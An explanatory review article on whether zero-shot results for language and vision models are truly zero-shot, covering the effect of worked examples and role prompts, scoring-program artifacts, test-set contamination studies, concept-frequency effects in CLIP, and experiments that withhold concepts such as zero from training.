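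The examples seemed to help at first, but Cheng and colleagues traced the improvement to common scoring programs, which take the last number in the output as the answer and can therefore misread a correct boxed answer. Examples ending in "So the answer is" led the models to end their answers in a form the programs could read. When the researchers replaced the questions and solutions in the examples with "xxx" but kept that phrase, part of the benefit remained. It disappeared when they replaced the phrase too.

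The prompt without examples scored highest on GSM8K when the scoring program read the answer in the box. The comparison was uneven, because Cheng and colleagues had corrected only the scores without examples. They then corrected all the scores and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples from the training data, including choosing the most similar problems or those with the longest solutions. Accuracy was usually about the same as without examples, or lower. A few settings scored higher on GSM8K, typically by about 0.2 points, but nearly all settings scored lower on MATH.

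Older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the smallest LLaMA3.2 model still improved considerably with worked examples, even with the scoring corrected. Cheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models have learned these patterns of reasoning from the many worked solutions in their training data, while weaker ones still need to copy the steps from the prompt.

Better examples made a small difference. Examples with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than the usual ones. In at least one case, Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six examples, they also beat the prompt without examples.

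### Whether the models ignore the examples

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples. They replaced half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX", and in most settings accuracy hardly fell. They also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In Qwen2.5-7B, these weights were low on the examples and much higher on the instructions and the question.

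Another of their results complicates this. On GSM8K, LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same problems. The examples changed which problems the model got wrong, but hardly how many. Low attention weights on individual tokens can still add up to an influence, and even a small influence may change the course of a long chain of reasoning. It is safer to say that the examples did not make the models better at mathematics.

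### Examples that make reasoning models worse

Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning with a checker, to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. For each question, they searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones and put these in the prompt with their full solutions.

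Every model did worse with the examples on both tests, including two that had been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the same kind of text as in the examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, three examples lowered accuracy by 4% to 8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the individual figures are rough, but accuracy fell in every case.

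Wang and colleagues found that the models sometimes copied steps from an example problem that only looked similar, and sometimes missed the useful idea in an example. In one case, the example was about arrangements with no two neighbours together. The question asked for ways to choose chairs so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row but allows two. The model applied the stricter rule from the example.

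They describe the effect with a product of two probabilities. If x is the question, z the reasoning, y the answer and D the examples, then

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

so the examples can mislead the model while it reasons and again while it answers. Deleting them before the model writes its answer removes D from the last factor. This recovered some of the loss, though not all of it. A longer procedure worked better. The model compares the example with the question, writes down which ideas carry over, and then solves the question with those notes but without the example. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, rose from 34.0% without examples to 48.0% on AIME. A similar solved problem can thus be worth having, but this method is no longer zero-shot, since the notes come from a labelled example.

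Examples mislead small models more easily than large ones. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tested models with eight logic problems as examples, adding distracting details and shuffling the premises but leaving the reasoning and answers correct. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-14B lost 9.3% and Qwen2.5-72B lost 4.9%, while stronger recent models stayed within about 2% of their earlier scores. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports that in three small models that take both pictures and text, the first example caused between 86% and 100% of the total loss of accuracy.

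### What developers advise

The companies that make these models give conflicting advice about examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, tells developers to start without examples and add a few only if the output has complex requirements. It also calls "think step by step" unnecessary for these models and sometimes harmful. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including examples and adds that clear ones can replace the instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, lists examples among the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. None of the three guides gives test scores for its advice.

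The purpose of the examples explains much of the conflict. In Google's illustration, a model asked to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms picks the longer one because it gives more detail. After two examples in which the shorter explanation wins, it picks the shorter one. The model already had the facts about snow, but pretraining could not have taught it that this user wanted brevity. A competition problem has the same right answer for every user, so an example adds much less.

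Examples can also show a model a company's private conventions, such as naming variables my_variable instead of myVariable. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* includes a prompt that states this rule and then shows one correct answer. Stating the rule may be enough for the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to describe a project's code conventions in words, but for visual design it says they can supply a reference image to convey details that are hard to describe.

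Telling a model to reason has also become less important. According to Anthropic, several of its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, always have reasoning switched on. Developers control the amount of reasoning with a separate setting, and Anthropic reports that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly stopped it from reasoning only when that setting was low.

### Telling the model that it is an expert

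Many users begin a prompt with a role, such as "You are an expert mathematician." Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested such roles on 20 models and seven benchmarks. They combined the role with an instruction to think step by step and placed it before the question, after it or both. To select roles for the open models, they asked each model 100 times which of eight roles suited the task, then tested its two most frequent answers.

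Here are four of the results, in percent:

| Model and test | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best role prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12b, algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 20.9 | 23.2 | 67.3 |
| Gemma3-12b, science questions (OpenBookQA) | 85.4 | 32.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-4.1, science questions (OpenBookQA) | 79.4 | 87.2 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.8 | 87.0 | 85.8 |

Khan and colleagues report that role prompts beat both plain prompts in about two-thirds of the combinations of model and test. But for each combination, they show only the role and position that scored best on the test questions. Each open model was tried with six role prompts (two roles in three positions) and two plain prompts. If all eight were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, a role prompt would score best 75% of the time, so the two-thirds figure is no evidence that roles help in general.

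Luck cannot explain a gain of 44 points, but the way answers were scored might. AQuA-RAT has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%. Without a role, Gemma3-12b scored barely above that, even though it solved 86% of the GSM8K problems. The scoring program looks for the first text that fits the answer format, such as a capital letter from A to E, and a long reply can contain such text before the answer. The role may have changed the layout of the reply more than the quality of the reasoning. When the role was "poet", Gemma2-9b scored 3.9% on AQuA-RAT, well below guessing, which also suggests that the program could not read some of the answers.

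Replacing "expert" with "amateur" lowered accuracy in all 18 combinations that Khan and colleagues tried, usually by less than six points. Since they had picked the "expert" prompts because those scored high, any change of wording was likely to lower accuracy somewhat. On the algebra test, the role "politician" beat the best expert role by less than one point for each of two OpenAI models. Khan and colleagues did not test reasoning models.

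Scoring may also explain a strange result with the step-by-step sentence. *Effectiveness of Zero-Shot-CoT in Japanese Prompts* (Takayama and Frank, 2025) added the sentence to multiple-choice exam questions in Japanese and English. GPT-3.5 lost six points in Japanese and two in English, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 66.6% to 33.2% in Japanese and from 68.2% to 25.8% in English. Takayama and Frank suggest that the newer model already reasons unprompted, so the sentence is redundant or disruptive. That could explain a small loss, but a fall to about the level of guessing among four options looks more like a scoring program picking the wrong letter out of a longer reply.

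### Language models that control robots

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave several language models control of a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, for ten household and industrial tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Each model also had five practice episodes, so the result is not strictly zero-shot. The practice provided no solved examples, but it gave the models experience of the task, and they might well have failed more often without it.

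The result of such a test also depends on the commands the model can give. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on robots that included a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, and varied the controls from direct motor commands to more abstract ones. If a model can command a robot to walk forward, other software has to keep the robot upright, and that software may have had extensive training in walking.

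## Was the test really unseen? Evidence from 2019 to 2026

A tester can leave solved examples out of a prompt, but it is much harder to know what was in the billions of words or hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures used to pretrain a model. In 2017, Xian and colleagues could find test classes in the ImageNet training data by comparing two lists of names, but web data doesn't come with a list of the classes it contains.

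If a model is tested on school arithmetic, its training data might contain the test questions and their answers, so it could repeat an answer without working anything out. Or the data might contain none of these questions but thousands of similar ones with solutions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three such problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still need to reason about its fourth problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve its 10,001st. Li and Flanigan (2023) argue in *Task Contamination* that once a task's training examples are in the pretraining data, a test of that task is no longer zero-shot.

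Even a new kind of problem will involve familiar concepts, such as trains and prices. Researchers don't usually call this contamination, since no model could follow a description made entirely of unfamiliar words. But accuracy depends heavily on how familiar the concepts are.

### The developers' searches for copied items

GPT-2's developers checked how many of the eight-word runs in six common test sets also appeared in the model's training data. The overlap ranged from 1% to 6% and averaged 3.2%. The same test sets shared an average of 5.9% of their runs with their own official training sets. About 15% of the news passages in CoQA, a reading test, were in GPT-2's training data, and the model scored about three points higher on those passages. CoQA's questions and answers were not in the training data, because the test came out after OpenAI had finished collecting web links. On LAMBADA,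 excluding every passage with any overlap lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 62.9%.

GPT-3's developers tried to delete overlaps between the training data and the tests before training, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they made a "clean" version of each test by removing every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, then compared GPT-3's scores on the clean and full versions.

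The search flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the tests, but most scores hardly changed without the flagged items. In three reading tests it flagged over 90% of the items, but every match the developers inspected in those tests was a source passage without its questions and answers. They found 132 problems from the Winograd test of pronouns in the training data, in a different format from the test prompts, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean version. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the score fell by three points. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the copied questions were easier.

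CLIP's developers used a program to find near-duplicates between the training and test images, and checked the matches by eye. They found none in 9 of 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest effect was 0.6 points on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs in which 12.1% of the images had duplicates. This implies that CLIP was about five points more accurate on those images than on the rest of Birdsnap (0.6/0.121). In a test of naming the country where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images had duplicates, but the effect was only 0.2 points. The captions of the duplicates often did not mention the place.

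These checks are good evidence that exact copies did not produce the headline results, but weaker evidence about anything else. A search for matching strings misses paraphrases, and CLIP's developers could not check how many duplicates their program missed among 400 million pictures. Items with and without copies can also differ in difficulty. In one video dataset, CLIP seemed to do 20% worse on the duplicates because many were black frames between scenes. Most importantly, the searches looked only for test items, so they could not measure how many other examples of each task or class were in the training data.

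### Planting a test in the training data

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH competition problems and their solutions. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, or about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to near the maximum.

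The models had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. In both cases accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, no matter how many copies of the original problems the model had trained on.

Memorised answers were also fragile, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a solution. A language model's temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable next token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

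Models this small can't solve competition problems at all, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few copies of the test would help a model that could solve half the problems without them. The effect of a few copies was also hard to see in the scores. A single copy left accuracy near zero, but in almost all the models it made the test text more predictable than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training would.

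Outsiders usually cannot search the training data of commercial models, so they look for signs of memorization in the models' answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a test that hides part of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to restore it. Leading commercial models restored missing answer options from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, far more often than expected by chance. Some options are easy to guess, such as the next number in a series, but a model can rarely work out the exact wording of a missing option by reasoning.

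*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a method called CoDeC, which uses the model's confidence in a test item x, measured as the average log-probability of its tokens:

Δ(x) = confidence in x after other items from the same dataset − confidence in x alone

If the item is new, the other items usually help by showing the format and subject, so Δ is positive. If the model has memorised the item, the extra text tends to disrupt its recall, so Δ is negative. For example, if the average log-probability is −2.0 for the item alone and −1.6 after five others, Δ is +0.4, which suggests that the model has not memorised the item.

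### Datasets newer than the model

Li and Flanigan wanted to detect documented tasks as well as copied items. They tested 12 language models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA, on 16 classification datasets. Some datasets came out before developers collected a model's training data, and others came out afterwards. For each model and dataset, they checked whether the model did better than a rule that gives every item the most common label.

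Models beat the rule of always guessing the most common label significantly more often on the older datasets. The newer datasets were no harder for models fine-tuned on labelled examples, whose accuracy showed no relation to the year of release. Li and Flanigan also asked each model to write training examples for each task, and treated success as a sign that it had been trained on the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote such examples for 13 of the 16 datasets. In 51 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the training data and the model could not produce an example. The model beat the rule by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairs.

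This striking result shows less than it seems to. The open models hardly beat the rule on the old datasets either, so many of the 51 failures are probably due to weak models rather than new tasks. A model that understands a task's name may also be able to invent an example of it, so writing one successfully does not prove that the model had seen the task before. All 12 models date from 2023 or earlier.

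Two other findings are harder to explain away. In a test that asks for SQL database queries, some models reproduced the dataset's exact queries even though the prompt did not name the tables, and they can hardly have guessed the names. The other finding concerns a dataset about statements from the US Federal Reserve. It came out after the training cutoff of the GPT-3 models, but its creators had already run those models on it. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then trained on what the creators had submitted, which would mean that a test can leak before it is published.

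Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, examined the date comparison itself. They had OpenAI's o4-mini turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025 into 1,643 questions that need several steps of reasoning. Eight models, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025, did no worse on questions from papers posted after their cutoff than on earlier ones, and scored 2.2 points higher on average.

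The researchers then took abstracts of such papers and blanked out important terms for the models to fill in. Now most scores fell after the cutoff. The table shows the change in percentage points for two groups of models, each tested on its own set of papers:

| Model | Change after the cutoff, fill-in-the-blank questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | −5.3 |
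| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | −0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −1.5 |

Rewriting had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on problems released after their training cutoffs, but this pattern disappeared when o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers known to be in the published training data of OLMo 2, an open model. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the rewritten ones, a wide gap, though the sample of papers is small.

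A drop after the cutoff therefore mainly measures how well a model remembers wording. Zhang and colleagues stress that the lack of a drop does not show that a test is uncontaminated, since rewritten questions from papers known to be in the training data show no drop either. Even if a model cannot match a question to its source, the question may still test knowledge the model learned from that source.

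### How often CLIP had met a concept

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how accuracy depends on the number of training pictures of a concept. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names such as "goldfish" and nouns from captions, and counted each one in five collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They searched the captions for the words and ran an image-tagging program on the pictures, counting a pair only when the concept appeared in both. This mattered because in 5% to 36% of the pairs, the picture and the caption shared no listed concept.

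Across ten CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency f:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

where a and b depend on the model and the test. If b is 10 points, going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds 10 points, and the next 10 points take 9,000 more pictures. The 24 image generators that they tested followed the same pattern, with the quality of the generated pictures in place of accuracy.

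Common concepts may have more near-copies of test images in the training data, which could explain the straight-line relation. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million. CLIP models trained on the rest were much less accurate overall, but the relation remained. It also appeared in models trained only on artificial pictures and captions.

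The "Let It Wag!" test contains 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts in the pretraining data, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap was smaller for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for every point on ImageNet.

Rare things may also be hard to recognise for other reasons. A wormsnake looks much like other small snakes, and the model may learn little from its name. The frequencies therefore don't prove that more pictures alone would close the gap, but they support the view that, for a common class, a prompt mostly draws on what CLIP has already learned from captions. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that such results are not zero-shot generalization. This is true if "zero-shot" refers to new concepts, but CLIP's developers had used the term for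 new datasets.

A picture can also combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(c₁, c₂) = log [ p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) p(c₂)) ]

Here p(c₁, c₂) is how often two words occur in the same caption, and p(c₁) and p(c₂) are how often each occurs at all. If one caption in 1,000 mentions a broom and one in 1,000 mentions a spaniel, one in a million would mention both by chance. If only one in ten million does, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is −2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies keeps a pair from getting a low PMI just because its words are rare.

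Qu and Xie generated 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from an ImageNet class together with some other object, and asked a CLIP model to name the ImageNet class. The correlation between accuracy and the average PMI of all the word pairs in a picture's description was 0.99. CLIP was 18 points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest average PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. For the PMI of the two main objects alone, the correlation was 0.97 and the gap 14 points. Correlations this high must be between averages over many pictures, since CLIP is either right or wrong about each one, and chance plays a much larger part in individual answers.

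Because generated pictures of odd combinations may look odd in other ways, Qu and Xie also pasted a small second object into real ImageNet photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. Larger models narrowed the gap on the generated pictures only slightly, from 14.8 points to 13.4. CLIP can therefore handle new combinations of familiar things, but less accurately.

### Withholding zero

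Controlling all of a model's training is the cleanest way to know what it has not seen. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether language models could work out how to use zero. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters, the size of a small GPT-2, on web text after removing mathematical symbols and any digits outside dates and times. They turned most numbers into words, so the text could still contain "zero" and "nothing".

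Next they trained it on 10,000 sums with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. No sum had a zero on the left or an answer of exactly zero, so the symbol 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10 and 20. The test used sums such as 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and 3 − 3 = 0.

The model failed, and so did versions without language pretraining and two open models with about a billion parameters. Scores rose quickly when solved examples involving zero were added to the training set. The pretrained model got more than 60% of the test right with 64 of these examples and more than 90% with 1,024. A model without language pretraining needed about twice as many to do as well.

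When the researchers withheld other digits instead, the model did best on middle digits, such as 4 and 5, and worst on 0 and 9. They suggest that it can place a missing digit between its neighbours but has trouble when the digit lies outside the range of the others.

Of the tests in this group, this one comes closest to presenting a wholly new concept, at least within arithmetic. But it also removed nearly everything that might have replaced the examples. An attribute-based classifier gets a description of the zebra, while this model was never told that 0 means "nothing". A person who had never seen the symbol would also need some clue to its meaning, and the answers 10 and 20 provide one only to somebody who understands place value. The experiment shows that small models do not discover a symbol's meaning by themselves. It doesn't test whether they could use a definition, or whether much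 larger models would do better.

### Withholding thirty verbs

Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026), in *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, withheld much less. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on about 14,900 labelled uses of verbs to detect whether a verb is metaphorical, as in "The committee absorbed the cost". They removed every example of 30 verbs from the fine-tuning data and tested the model on those verbs and on 30 others it had trained on.

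The score was F1, which combines the share of metaphors the model finds with the share of its "metaphor" answers that are right:

| Information available to the model | Verbs in the training data | Withheld verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.817 | 0.672 |
| Sentence with the verb hidden | 0.746 | 0.681 |
| Verb alone | 0.689 | 0.551 |
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Hiding the withheld verbs made no real difference, so the model must have relied on the rest of the sentence. What it had learned about sentences carried over to new verbs. It scored lower on these verbs mostly because it missed more metaphors, finding 57% of them compared with 78% for the other verbs.

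This is the old split into seen and unseen classes, with verbs instead of animals. The task was familiar, and all 30 verbs, which include "make", "go" and "find", certainly appeared in RoBERTa's pretraining data, so only their labels were new. Kurtyigit and colleagues found that the model did no better on the more common verbs among the 30, which suggests that frequency in pretraining did not explain its success.

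### Solving open problems

A model can't have seen the answer to an unsolved problem, because nobody has written it down. Even the best benchmark can't guarantee this. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

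The model could not have copied this result, and repeating the accepted conjecture would have led it to the opposite conclusion. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that language models only return what people have already written.

The answer and the argument for it were new. The problem had been in print for 80 years, along with attempts to solve it, and proving theorems is a heavily documented task that developers also include in post-training. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can go beyond its examples within a familiar field, but it provides no evidence about fields for which the model has no examples.

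Open problems also have limits as tests. Each can be used only once, a failure is weak evidence because people have failed too, and developers may announce only the successes. Solving one can show that a model is able to do something new, but not how often it succeeds.

### Building a clean test

Testers now combine several precautions, because each one covers a different gap:

| Precaution | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
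|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data for test items | Exact copies | Paraphrases, and models whose data is secret |
| Rewording questions or changing their numbers | Recall of a memorised answer | Practice on similar problems |
| Writing the questions after the training cutoff | Copies in pretraining | Documented tasks, and leaks during testing |
| Removing a task or concept from the training data | Familiarity with that task or concept | Whether large models behave the same way |
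| Using unsolved problems | Any existing answer | Familiar methods, and the rate of success |

If only the questions have to be new, testers usually write fresh ones or generate many versions of old ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* points to variants of GSM8K that replace a fixed list of questions in this way. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* goes further and changes the data structure underlying a problem, so remembering numbers from the original doesn't help. The new versions must be as hard as the originals, or a lower score may reflect harder questions rather than the loss of memorized answers.

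Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on release dates alone to check for leaks. They ask test builders to document exactly how they wrote their questions. They also want reports to include how much a model's score varies when the wording of a problem changes but its core does not. A large variation is a warning sign even if the average score is high.

To claim that a task or concept was new to a model, a tester needs more than new questions. The tester also needs to know what the model trained on, including any practice in post-training. Li and Flanigan urge developers to publish their training data for this reason. If the data isn't public, the only safe options are to train a model on filtered text, as Zeng and colleagues did, or to claim only that the questions were new.
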